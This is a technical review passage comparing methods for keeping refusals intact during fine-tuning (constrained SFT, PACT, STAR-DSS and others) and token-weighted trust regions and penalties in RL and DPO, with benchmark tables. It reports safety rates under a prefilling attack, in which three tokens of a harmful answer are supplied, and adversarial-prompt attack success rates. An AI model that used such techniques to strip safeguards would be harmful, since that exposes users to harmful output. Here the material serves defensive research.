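The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and harmless data. The safe rates below are for HEx-PHI requests, first with the model writing the whole response and then with three tokens of a harmful answer supplied.

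| Training data and method | Safe rate | Safe rate with harmful opening | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, GSM8K | 99.4% | 90.3% | 26.7 |
| GSM8K, ordinary SFT | 96.7% | 47.0% | 42.9 |
| GSM8K, constrained SFT | 98.8% | 50.3% | 35.6 |
| GSM8K, real preview | 98.5% | 60.6% | 38.2 |
| GSM8K, neutral preview | 99.4% | 62.4% | 40.8 |
| Samsum, ordinary SFT | 69.1% | 30.6% | 52.7 |
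| Samsum, constrained SFT | 69.7% | 36.1% | 50.1 |
| Samsum, real preview | 94.8% | 49.4% | 51.1 |
| Samsum, neutral preview | 96.7% | 56.7% | 51.7 |

On Samsum, the neutral preview prevented most of the safety loss and lowered the summary score by only one point. Constrained SFT hardly helped, much as in Qi and colleagues' own runs without warm-up. Warm-up alone also prevented most of the damage from Samsum in their experiments, so a fair comparison would test previews against ordinary SFT with warm-up.

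The neutral preview did better than the real one on every measure, probably because a real preview reveals part of the answer. A nonsensical string worked almost as well as the neutral phrase. Liu and colleagues didn't test harmful data. There is less reason to expect protection in that case, because the model would still learn the rest of each harmful answer.

### Cost, extra models and refusal phrases

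These methods differ in what a developer must have before fine-tuning. The added training times come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | What determines the treatment of a token | Models needed besides the one being trained | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT | Position | Original aligned model | 5–7%, or 48% in PACT's comparison |
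| LookAhead Tuning | Position | None | 2–3% |
| Safety token regularisation | Up to three refusal words | Original aligned model | 34% |
| PACT | 50 words, with some role for position | Original aligned model and its base model | 60% |
| TOSS | Two reference models' probabilities | A harmful and a useful reference | Two more training runs and a scoring pass |
| STAR-DSS | A guardrail's judgement of the text so far | Original aligned model and a guardrail | Repeated guardrail passes over each response |

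PACT also used 82% more memory than ordinary SFT. It needs the base model to choose the tokens, though only once, and some developers release only the aligned version. Safety token regularisation and the position-based methods don't need the base model. TOSS needs a collection of harmful examples broad enough to train its reference.

Position-based methods need no list of refusal words, but their short window assumes the model refuses at the start. PACT and safety token regularisation depend more directly on wording. Their lists came from English refusals, so a model that refuses in another language, or redirects the user without saying "I cannot", might get less protection. PACT worked well with added adversarial training prompts that began with an apology and a refusal. Its HarmBench ASR was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for the same prompts without that prefix.

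TOSS and STAR-DSS can recognise harmful content in unfamiliar wording, but only as well as their auxiliary models can. When a guardrail missed 18% of the harmful examples instead of 3%, safety fell by 23 points with simple filtering and by about 4 with STAR-DSS. STAR-DSS is less sensitive to such errors because it judges each response repeatedly instead of keeping or discarding it based on a single decision.

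## Trust regions that are tighter early in the response

The position-weighted constraints on SFT aim to preserve refusals. In reinforcement learning, tighter early limits are meant to keep training stable, because an early change alters the prefix of every later token. In June 2026, Mao and colleagues at Tencent used this reasoning to develop Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO). It starts from DPPO's rule for dropping updates, which uses the same total-variation threshold δ at every token. CPPO varies this threshold along the response and also limits the divergence accumulated so far.

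### Why the remaining length enters the error

As before, let μ be the rollout policy, π the policy being trained and qₜ the ratio of their probabilities for token t. With R for the reward of a response of T tokens, the true change in expected reward is

E[ R (q₁q₂ … q_T − 1) ], with responses sampled from μ.

The bracket splits into one term per token:

q₁q₂ … q_T − 1 = Σₜ (qₜ − 1) × (qₜ₊₁ … q_T).

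For two tokens this reads (q₁ − 1)q₂ + (q₂ − 1), which is indeed q₁q₂ − 1. Each term multiplies the change at one token by the ratios of all later tokens. The surrogate objective replaces those later ratios with 1, so its error is

E[ R Σₜ (qₜ − 1)(1 − qₜ₊₁ … q_T) ].

Mao and colleagues bound each factor separately. The reward has absolute value at most ξ. The average of |qₜ − 1| is 2uₜ, where uₜ is the average total variation at token t. The average absolute value of the last factor is twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response.

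To bound that distance, imagine both policies continuing from the same prefix, with their random draws coordinated so that they agree as often as possible. At each token they disagree with a probability equal to the total variation there, which is at most some limit ℓ. Over the T − t remaining tokens, the chance of any disagreement is at most (T − t)ℓ. Multiplying the factors gives

error ≤ 4ξℓ Σₜ (T − t) uₜ.

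In a 1,000-token response, the coefficient is 999 for the first token, 1 for the second-to-last and 0 for the last. If every divergence equals the threshold δ, the sum is 2ξT(T − 1)δ², the bound on which DPPO is based.

### How much depends on the order

This derivation makes early tokens look more important than they are. In the earlier coin example, the trained policy raised the probability of "heads" from 0.5 to 0.8 at both positions, and the surrogate was wrong by 0.18. If only the first token had changed, the surrogate would have been exactly right, because an early change causes an error only in combination with a later one.

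The bound has the same structure. If each position has a fixed divergence regardless of the prefix, the bound is 4ξ times the sum, over all pairs of positions, of the product of the pair's two divergences. Reversing the order of the divergences leaves this sum unchanged.

The coefficient T − t appears because, for each pair of tokens, the proof uses the average divergence for the earlier token and the largest permitted divergence for the later one. It uses the largest value as a precaution, since the policies may disagree unusually strongly after the very tokens whose probabilities have changed. Whether they do depends on the prompt and the token, so it can't be determined from position alone.

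Mao and colleagues also use the fact that total variation can't exceed 1 to derive a tighter bound, which replaces (T − t)δ with 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ. With δ = 0.15, this coefficient is 0.15 when one token remains, 0.96 when 20 remain and practically 1 when 100 remain. In a response of several thousand tokens, it is therefore almost the same everywhere except near the end.

### The two limits in CPPO

CPPO gives each token a weight that falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to w_min at the last:

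wₜ = 1 − (1 − w_min)(t − 1)/(T − 1).

Let Dₜ be the total variation at token t, Sₜ the running sum of wₜDₜ, and Wₜ the running sum of the weights. A token is within the trust region if it satisfies both conditions:

wₜDₜ ≤ δ

Sₜ ≤ δ + δ_b Wₜ₋₁.

The first condition is the same as Dₜ ≤ δ/wₜ, a threshold that loosens as the response goes on. The second, the prefix budget, keeps the weighted average divergence of every prefix near or below δ_b, apart from an extra allowance of δ. Without that allowance, the first token would have a limit of δ_b instead of δ. As in DPPO, the trainer keeps any update that moves a token's probability back towards its rollout value, even if the token is outside the trust region.

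The table applies these rules to a five-token response with δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.02 and w_min = 0.8. Every update moves its token away from the rollout policy. The fifth column gives the limit on the weighted divergence under both conditions.

| Token | Divergence Dₜ | Threshold δ/wₜ | Weighted divergence wₜDₜ | Limit on wₜDₜ with the budget | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.150 | Keeps |
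| 2 | 0.02 | 0.158 | 0.019 | 0.140 | Keeps |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.140 | Keeps |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.136 | 0.041 | Drops |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.188 | 0.008 | −0.078 | Drops |

A uniform threshold of 0.15 drops only token 4. Position weights alone drop nothing, because the threshold has risen to 0.176 by token 4. With the budget, the large divergence at token 3 leaves little of the budget for token 4, and token 5 loses its update even though the two policies almost agree there.

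CPPO drops token 4's update, but the token's divergence remains, so it still counts towards the running sum. If it didn't count, the limit for token 5 would be 0.058 and the trainer would keep token 5's update.

### How tight the opening really is

With the same δ, position weights start at DPPO's threshold and only loosen it, so they never drop an update that DPPO would keep. Any extra strictness comes from the prefix budget, which doesn't tighten the limit on the first token either. In the earlier "Sure" example, CPPO would therefore let the word's probability pass 50% after four rollout cycles, just as DPPO does.

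The slope is also gentle. With w_min = 0.8, the threshold rises only from 0.15 to 0.1875 over the whole response. In a response of 8,000 tokens, the fifth token has a weight of 0.9999. Constrained SFT, by contrast, used a coefficient 20 times higher for the second to fifth tokens than for later ones.

The budget has more effect. Over the first ten tokens of a long response, DPPO allows a total divergence of 1.5, while CPPO allows about 0.33. But unused budget carries over, so if the first 1,000 tokens average a divergence of 0.005, roughly the next 115 could each reach 0.15 before the budget restricted anything. CPPO therefore restricts a response most when its early tokens have already diverged.

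### What the improvement bound supports

Mao and colleagues prove that if both limits hold throughout (ignoring the extra allowance, which adds a smaller term), then

true improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)(δ/w_min)δ_b.

DPPO's bound has δ² in place of (δ/w_min)δ_b. The proof requires weights that fall no faster than the coefficient T − t, as they do in the straight-line schedule. The table gives the largest error each bound allows for an 8,000-token response with rewards between 0 and 1, using the values from the example.

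| Limits in force | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| Uniform threshold only | 2,880,000 |
| Uniform threshold and a limit on the whole response's average | 768,000 |
| Uniform threshold and a limit on every prefix's average | 384,000 |
| The same prefix limit with position weights | 480,000 |

Most of the reduction in the bound comes from limiting the average divergence. Applying the limit to every prefix further halves the bound. Adding the position weights then raises it by a quarter, because dividing by 0.8 loosens the late thresholds, so the theory that motivates the weights gives its best guarantee without them.

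None of these figures is a useful guarantee, since the actual error can't be anywhere near that large. The tighter version of the bound still allows far too much error, about 640 with equal weights. It also doesn't cover CPPO's falling weights, because the proof requires the weights to fall no faster than the bound's coefficient, and in this version the coefficient is nearly constant along the response.

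The theorem also assumes that the policies stay within the limits, but the algorithm's mask only removes some of the updates that would take them further out. In addition, the experiments use DPPO's 20-token estimate of total variation, which can be too low. CPPO therefore has to be judged by its experimental results rather than by the theorem.

### Results on competition mathematics

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the 17,000 problems in DAPO-Math-17k. Responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long, or 16,000 for the largest model. They scored each model by its average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, with 16 attempts per problem.

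The comparison included DPPO with the same δ and divergence estimator. CISPO caps the ratio that weights each token's gradient but never removes the gradient. MinPRO adds information about the prefix to CISPO. The two whole-response masks are versions of Li and colleagues' trust region masking.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.91% | 8.89% | 23.96% | 38.19% |
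| CISPO | 28.82% | 11.87% | 29.58% | Collapsed |
| MinPRO | 27.71% | 11.04% | 29.72% | 48.12% |
| DPPO | 28.19% | 10.90% | 28.89% | 49.23% |
| Whole-response mask, largest KL | 25.21% | 9.72% | 26.73% | 20.27% |
| Whole-response mask, average KL | 26.87% | 11.70% | 27.98% | 48.96% |
| CPPO | 31.88% | 12.78% | 31.11% | 54.79% |

CPPO had the highest score in every column, between 1.9 and 5.6 points above DPPO. The gap was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model. Mao and colleagues attribute this to its longer responses, where an early change affects more tokens. But length alone may not explain the larger gap, because that run also used a different δ, more responses per prompt, and eight updates per batch instead of two or four.

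The smaller gaps are less certain. Each score summarises 1,440 attempts at the 90 problems in the three competitions, and CPPO's lead over DPPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base is 27 correct answers. Each score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same problems. Because checkpoint scores are noisy, this selection inflates every method's score, and it does so more for methods whose scores fluctuate more. The results table does not include the variation between runs or scores on problems that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

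Unlike DPPO, CPPO also adapted its divergence budget, δ_b, to each response on the base models, where divergence is large at first. Mao and colleagues set δ_b to the 90th percentile of the response's token-level divergences, limited to between 0.02 and 0.04. A response that has diverged more can therefore get up to twice the budget of one that has diverged less, which works against the purpose of having a budget. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CPPO still beat DPPO with δ_b fixed at 0.03, so the adjustment probably isn't the source of the gain.

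All the tasks were mathematics, and the training had no penalty towards the starting model, so the results don't bear on refusals.

### Whether the order of the thresholds matters

Mao and colleagues tested the two limits separately on the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. Position weights without the budget and the budget with equal weights both did better than DPPO. Combining the two limits gave the highest validation score.

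Since the weights only loosen DPPO's threshold, their benefit might come from permitting more change overall. A shuffled control tested this by keeping the same set of thresholds within each response but assigning them to tokens at random, so the average strictness and the variety stayed the same. The ordered version did better, which is the most direct evidence that position itself contributes to CPPO's gain. The constrained SFT experiments lacked this kind of control.

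It is still a single comparison on a small model. The ordered and shuffled thresholds can treat a token differently only if its divergence lies between 0.15 and 0.1875. Such tokens are probably uncommon, so a clear effect is surprising, and the comparison is worth repeating with several random seeds. A reversed schedule, loose at the start and strict at the end, would be a stronger test. If the theory is right, the reversed schedule should do worse than the shuffled one.

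Other ablations used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Measuring divergence by KL instead of total variation gave similar results, as did grouping all tokens other than the sampled one when computing the divergence. The method also outperformed DPPO at nearby values of δ_b and w_min.

Mao and colleagues also applied the KL version's two thresholds, 0.1 nats for any token and 0.002 for the average, to whole responses, but this did no better than DPPO. They conclude that the prefix budget matters more than the threshold values, but the whole-response version also discards every token of a response that fails. Testing a rule that limits the whole response's average but drops only individual tokens would separate the two effects.

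Both models in these ablations have 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much each limit contributed to the 5.6-point gain on the largest model.

### Correcting for the prefix instead

The product of ratios can also be split in the other direction:

q₁q₂ … q_T − 1 = Σₜ (q₁ … qₜ₋₁) × (qₜ − 1).

Now each token's change is multiplied by the ratios of the tokens *before* it. The surrogate drops this factor too, and by this accounting the missing correction grows towards the end of the response. Several methods try to restore it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact weight for a token's gradient is the product of all ratios up to and including its own. Because that product swings wildly in long responses, their method, MinPRO, replaces the earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

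weight = min(q₁, …, qₜ₋₁) × qₜ, limited to the range from 0 to 5.

If the earlier ratios are 1.1, 0.2 and 1.3 and the current one is 1, the exact weight is 0.29, MinPRO's is 0.2 and GRPO's is 1. The ratio of 0.2 means the current policy would rarely have written this prefix, so MinPRO gives less weight to the tokens that follow.

The minimum ratio can only fall as the prefix grows. If one token in 1,000 had a ratio below 0.5, about 95% of 3,000-token prefixes would contain at least one such token, and in those cases MinPRO would at least halve the weight of the next token. MinPRO therefore tends to reduce the influence of late tokens, whereas CPPO's position weights give them more freedom.

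Lei and colleagues tested MinPRO by training on old responses. The table gives Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. M2PO is a clipping method designed for stale data.

| Method | 0–15 updates old | 32–47 updates old | 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| M2PO | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| MinPRO | 59.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

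MinPRO was far better than GRPO on stale data, but most of that gap comes from how CISPO caps ratios, which MinPRO also does. The prefix factor added 0.6 to 2.6 points over CISPO. Even with responses more than 250 updates old, MinPRO scored 57.2%.

Using the minimum seems to matter less than avoiding the full product. With responses 64 to 79 updates old, the geometric mean of the ratios scored 57.3%, one point below the minimum, while the full product scored 52.7%. In Mao and colleagues' tests, MinPRO did slightly worse than CISPO on both 1.7-billion-parameter models, but it trained the 30-billion-parameter model successfully, while training with CISPO collapsed.

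### Limits that widen with the prefix

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full product and widens its clipping range with position. Its method, CTPO, allows the logarithm of the product to range from −0.025√t to 0.05√t at token t. The product may therefore lie between 0.98 and 1.05 at the first token, 0.78 and 1.65 at the hundredth, and 0.37 and 7.4 at token 1,600.

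The clipping range is tightest at the start and widens because the sum of the log-ratios varies more at later positions, not because fewer tokens remain. If the log-ratios of different tokens were independent, the standard deviation of their sum would grow as √t, and the measured values followed this curve closely. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, clipping affected almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones, while with the widening range it affected between 5% and 10% at every position.

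CTPO was tested on mathematics problems that the model could solve with the help of Python code. On Qwen3-14B, it averaged 58.8% across four competitions, compared with 54.6% for GRPO and 55.7% for CTPO with the fixed range. Most of the gain over the fixed range came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 65.0%. Accuracy on the other three rose by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a budget similar to CPPO's with equal weights. For every t, the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the first t tokens may not exceed tδ. EPIC turns this budget into a clipping range for the product of ratios and widens the range for prefixes that were less likely under the rollout policy.

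In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, averaged over three runs, EPIC scored 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for DAPO, 34.0% for CTPO and 28.7% for GRPO. CTPO's widening range gave no advantage over DAPO's fixed limits here, though all the rival methods used their default clipping settings. The comparison includes neither DPPO nor CPPO. CPPO scored higher on AIME with the same base model and training problems, but this doesn't show that it is better than EPIC, because Mao and colleagues generated eight times as many responses per batch and trained for longer.

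EPIC treats evenly spread clipping as a good sign. An earlier version of its clipping range, based on the raw probability of the prefix, concentrated clipping near the beginning of the response and left many later tokens almost unconstrained, which EPIC deliberately corrected. CPPO and EPIC both set a divergence budget for every prefix, but only CPPO also constrains early tokens more tightly.

### Tests outside mathematics

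Coding agents produce much longer sequences than models solving mathematics problems, because they work through many model calls and tool results. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends DPPO for such an agent. The extended method, C-DPPO, divides a total divergence budget across the whole sequence, using thresholds that adapt as the sequence proceeds. It also computes upper and lower bounds on the true total variation and allows for numerical errors in the recorded probabilities.

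On 100 terminal tasks, C-DPPO solved 37 with a 5-billion-parameter model and 44 with a 10-billion-parameter model, while DPPO solved 34 and 41. A three-task difference in each of two pairs of runs could be chance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shared budget from the effects of the other changes. The two methods disagreed about whether to keep or drop an update only about 5% of the time.

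*FlashREINFORCE* (November 2026), a method for training agents, goes back to a limit that ignores token position. It averages the divergence of the sampled tokens over a whole sequence and drops the sequence if the average exceeds a threshold that is the same for all lengths. Its predecessor limited the geometric mean of the ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001. That rule rejected up to 99% of the data in some runs, and training collapsed.

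## Weighting tokens by uncertainty or importance

A token's position is a poor guide to whether changing it will be useful or harmful. Some methods instead weight tokens by the model's uncertainty about the next token, or by how much a token contributes to the quality of the response. PACT's list of refusal words served a similar purpose, but only for refusals. The more general methods differ in which tokens they constrain most. Three reinforcement-learning methods put tighter constraints on tokens the model is sure of, while one SFT method puts them on tokens it is unsure of. In preference training, two methods use the same loss, but their papers describe its effect in opposite ways.

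Most of them measure uncertainty by entropy:

Hₜ = −Σ π(v | hₜ) ln π(v | hₜ), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all its probability to one next token and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two. Entropy rises further as the probability spreads across more tokens.

### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied reinforcement learning on a task slightly harder than the one a model had already learned. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from its old habits, and a uniform KL penalty resists exactly those departures. Their prioritised KL penalty therefore shrinks where the reference model is uncertain. At each token it is

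α Jₜᵏ ln( π(yₜ | hₜ)/π₀(yₜ | hₜ) ), with Jₜ = (H_max − Hₜ)/H_max.

Here Hₜ is the reference model's entropy, and H_max is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. J is 1 when the reference puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. The exponent k controls how quickly the penalty fades as the reference's entropy rises. At k = 150, the value in the paper's main test, and with a vocabulary of 20 characters, a token keeps 67% of the penalty if the reference splits its probability 99.9% to 0.1% between two options, 6% if the split is 99% to 1%, and almost none if it is 90% to 10%.

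They tested the penalty on an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that writes one character at a time. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, showing all the working, and then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49% of problems in which both numbers had eight digits. It typically failed when copying a number. After the seventh digit, it sometimes closed the bracket instead of writing a comma and continuing. At such tokens, J was on average 0.13 lower than elsewhere, enough to remove the penalty almost entirely.

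The prioritised penalty gave clearly higher accuracy than the ordinary one. Under it, the probability of the right choice rose at two of these tokens and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its initial level. In a separate test with nine random seeds per setting, values of k from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, but the error margins were wide. Performance dropped sharply when k was 10,000, which leaves little of the penalty in place.

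The uniform penalty in this comparison was very strong. Its coefficient was 5, so the penalty for one nat of divergence was five times the reward for a correct sum. If reward and penalty are on the same scale, the optimal policy would raise the success rate only from 49% to 54%. A smaller uniform coefficient might therefore have helped as much as the uncertainty weights.

### Holding confident tokens in larger models

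*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to both the KL penalty and the trust region. Its method, Archer, treats the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response as reasoning tokens. Many of these connect one step to the next, while low-entropy tokens mostly complete words or state facts. Archer applies no KL penalty to reasoning tokens and clips their probability ratio to between 0.5 and 1.5. For all other tokens, it uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 and clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

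The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks or two sets of programming problems. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 48.3% | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 49.7% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
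| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 53.3% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, programming | 17.0% | 26.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 23.9% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

On one of the programming benchmarks, GRPO scored 26.0%, while Archer scored 26.6% without its KL penalty, 27.7% with the same clipping range for all tokens, and 29.4% in full. Either raising the KL coefficient to 0.005 or widening the clipping range for reasoning tokens to between 0.4 and 1.6 removed almost all of the gain. The final settings were the best ones in these tests, so the 29.4% may somewhat overstate Archer's performance.

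The most relevant comparison is with a KL penalty of equal strength on every token. Liu and colleagues report that such a penalty slowed learning and lowered final performance, but their ablation varied the coefficient only for low-entropy tokens.

Archer's narrower clipping range also protects confident tokens less than it seems to. As with PPO, a limit on the probability ratio lets the most likely tokens shift the most in absolute terms. Even with the wider range, a token with a probability of 0.3 can move by only 0.15 in either direction, which is less than a near-certain token can fall with the narrower range. The KL penalty therefore matches the stated aim better than the clipping does.

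SENT, the method in Cao, Bai and colleagues' *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), also penalises only confident tokens, but its aim is to keep the model exploring. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy's probability on so few choices that it stops sampling alternatives, a problem known as entropy collapse. SENT applies a KL coefficient of 0.5 to the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. It raises the coefficient to 2 for about two in 10,000 of these, which combine a high probability with a high advantage, because reinforcing a token that is already likely reduces entropy the most. SENT also orders the training problems, starting with those on which the model's answers agree.

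These coefficients are at least 500 times as large as Archer's, strong enough to keep confident tokens near the reference rather than just stabilise training. The table shows how much each part contributes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO with ordered problems | 42.1% |
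| GRPO with the confident tokens left out of the loss | 42.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on confident tokens | 42.3% |
| The same, with the stronger penalty added | 43.3% |
| SENT, with ordered problems as well | 43.8% |

GRPO left the model worse than it was before training, so a method could beat GRPO without improving on the original model. Changing only the order of the problems helped about as much as the basic penalty, and so did leaving the confident tokens out of the loss. Archer also tested leaving them out, on Qwen3-4B, and reported 66.0%, compared with 67.1% when they were trained under the tighter limits. In both studies, constraining confident tokens was only slightly better than not training on them at all.

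### The reference's uncertainty or the policy's own

The prioritised penalty uses the reference model's entropy, which is fixed for a given prefix. Archer and SENT use the entropy of the policy being trained, so a token can move from one group to the other during training.

This difference would matter for refusals. Suppose the reference begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time. All three methods would at first penalise changes to that token. If training still brought "Sorry" and "Sure" to 50% each, the policy's entropy would rise to 0.69 nats. Archer and SENT might then count the token as uncertain and remove the penalty just as the refusal was weakening, while the prioritised penalty would stay as strong as before. The policy's own entropy makes more sense for preventing entropy collapse, because the penalty then applies to tokens that become too certain during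 training.

Weights based on the reference's entropy could also distinguish between openings that a position weight treats alike. Llama-2-7B-Chat nearly always responded to harmful requests with a stock refusal, whereas Olmo seldom began with "Okay", an opening that improved its mathematics, until reinforcement learning made it common. The entropy weight would probably preserve the refusal and leave the mathematics opening free to change. It would give little protection on borderline requests, though, where the reference might either refuse or answer. In published work, all three methods have been tested only on arithmetic, mathematics and programming, so their effect on refusals is unknown.

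### One preference loss with two explanations

Se-DPO and attention-weighted DPO both multiply each token's log-ratio ρₜ by a weight aₜ that averages 1 over the response. With the first sum over the preferred response and the second over the rejected one, the loss is

−E[ ln σ( β Σₜ aₜρₜ − β Σₜ aₜρₜ ) ].

Zhao and colleagues use a large weight to loosen the constraint on a token, while *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* uses it to tighten the constraint. The argument for tightening is that important tokens dominate the reward implied by the loss, so training is most likely to over-optimise them.

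Each description is partly right. Suppose two tokens in a preferred response have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The upward push on the first token's log-probability is three times as strong, so it rises more early in training. But to add 3 nats to the weighted sum, the first token needs a log-ratio of only 2 nats, while the second needs 6. Which effect is larger depends on how long training lasts and how easily each token's probability can change. In Se-DPO's runs, heavily weighted tokens accounted for a larger share of the implied reward. This doesn't show that the weights caused the larger share, because Se-DPO gives large weights to tokens whose log-ratios are already large.

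Se-DPO also uses the reference model's entropy. Its derivation treats each log-ratio as a noisy measurement of the token's true reward. The weights that give the least noisy total are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. The log-ratios varied more where the reference was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and variance. The formula therefore gives uncertain tokens less weight, which in Se-DPO means holding them closer to the reference, whereas the prioritised KL penalty lets them move further from it.

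In practice, Se-DPO sets its weights with a small neural network trained to reduce the preference loss. Any weights that separate the two responses can reduce this loss, so they may not match the formula. The weights normally keep changing throughout training. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, freezing them after a short warm-up gave a win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.2% for the full method and 29.6% for DPO.

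Attention-weighted DPO fixes its token weights before training. The starting model is used to judge which of the two responses is better, and the method records how much attention the judgment places on each token. It does this with the responses in both orders and averages the results. The tokens with the largest weights include "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn".

Both methods were tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In both studies, the model wrote the training responses and the reward model PairRM ranked them. Arena-Hard measures the win rate on difficult user requests, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10. Each study trained its own DPO baseline, and the evaluations differed, so only the changes within a study are comparable.

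| Benchmark | DPO → Se-DPO | DPO → attention-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 41.7% → 47.2% | 44.7% → 58.3% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 30.4% → 42.6% | 54.0% → 52.1% |
| MT-Bench, score | 8.0 → 7.4 | 6.7 → 7.2 |

Se-DPO's lower MT-Bench score shows that win rates on open-ended requests can improve while other abilities get worse. The model scored above 9 on writing, role play, science and the humanities, but between 3.9 and 4.6 on reasoning, programming and mathematics. When a different reward model ranked the responses, the overall score fell further, from 8.2 under DPO to 6.9 under Se-DPO.

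### Giving early tokens more weight in DPO

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao et al., 2025) proposes temporal-decay DPO (D²PO), which weights tokens by position alone. The weight is highest at the first token and decays along the response. If it fell by 1% per token, token 100 would have 37% of the first token's weight and token 300 would have 5%.

D²PO fits the exact theory of position-dependent penalties better than the other two methods do. The weights in Se-DPO and attention-weighted DPO depend on the tokens chosen, which the derivation doesn't allow. It does allow weights fixed by position, as in D²PO, and these then play the role of βₜ. D²PO's loss, designed to let early tokens contribute more to the reward, therefore also penalises early divergence most at its optimum.

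*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* criticises such rules for ignoring the tokens' content. Its experiments leave out D²PO but include TI-DPO, which combines a position-based weight with the size of each token's gradient. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.4% with TI-DPO, compared with 33.6% without further training and 49.0% with DPO. The comparison may be unfair to TI-DPO, because DPO's settings were tuned in a separate search and TI-DPO's weren't.

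Another test in the same paper isolates the effect of the first token's weight. Language models tend to attend strongly to the start of a text whatever it contains, so the method resets the first token's weight to the average. Without this correction, the first token had about 8% of the total weight, roughly 30 times the average. The length-adjusted win rate hardly changed, at 61.1% instead of 60.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.9 and the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.1% to 51.6%. Extra emphasis on the first token therefore brought no clear benefit in ordinary chat, where most openings are stock phrases, but this is little evidence about its effect on refusals.

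### A weaker push is different from a pull back

Some SFT methods give less weight in the loss to unlikely tokens, which would otherwise change the model most. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability under the model, while PriFT uses the token's probability under the frozen starting model. Neither loss contains a term that penalizes divergence from the starting model, so the weighting doesn't ensure that the model stays close to it.

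Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out the target distribution of each loss. For ordinary SFT, the target is the frequencies in the training data. PriFT multiplies these frequencies by the starting model's probabilities and rescales the result. DFT's weights change with the model, so it multiplies by the data frequencies again at every update and ends with all the probability on the most common token.

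The table applies these results to two cases and adds SFT with a forward KL penalty of coefficient 1. In the first case, the data continue a prefix with A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the starting model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the second, the data always continue with A, which the starting model gives a probability of only 10%.

| Loss | Target for A, first case | Target for A, second case |
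|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 60% | 100% |
| PriFT | 86% | 100% |
| DFT | 100% | 100% |
| SFT with a forward KL penalty | 70% | 55% |

Only the KL penalty produces a compromise between the data and the starting model. In the first case, PriFT and DFT make A more likely than it is in either the data or the starting model. The second case is typical of fine-tuning data, where most prefixes have a single continuation. In that case, the token weights affect how fast the model learns the training token, but not the probability at which learning stops.

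Hu and colleagues' measurements confirm that weighting the loss doesn't necessarily limit drift. Of the three methods they tracked, DFT moved the model furthest from its starting point in KL divergence, while ordinary SFT changed it comparatively little.

Models trained with the paper's own method, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), drifted much less than those trained with DFT. SPFT weights each token by the probability the frozen starting model assigns to it when shown the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, this equals the token's probability without the answer shown, times the factor by which the token changes the probability of the correct answer. The model being trained never sees the answer in its prompt. For programming, the frozen model sees an outline of the algorithm instead of the full code, which gave worse results.

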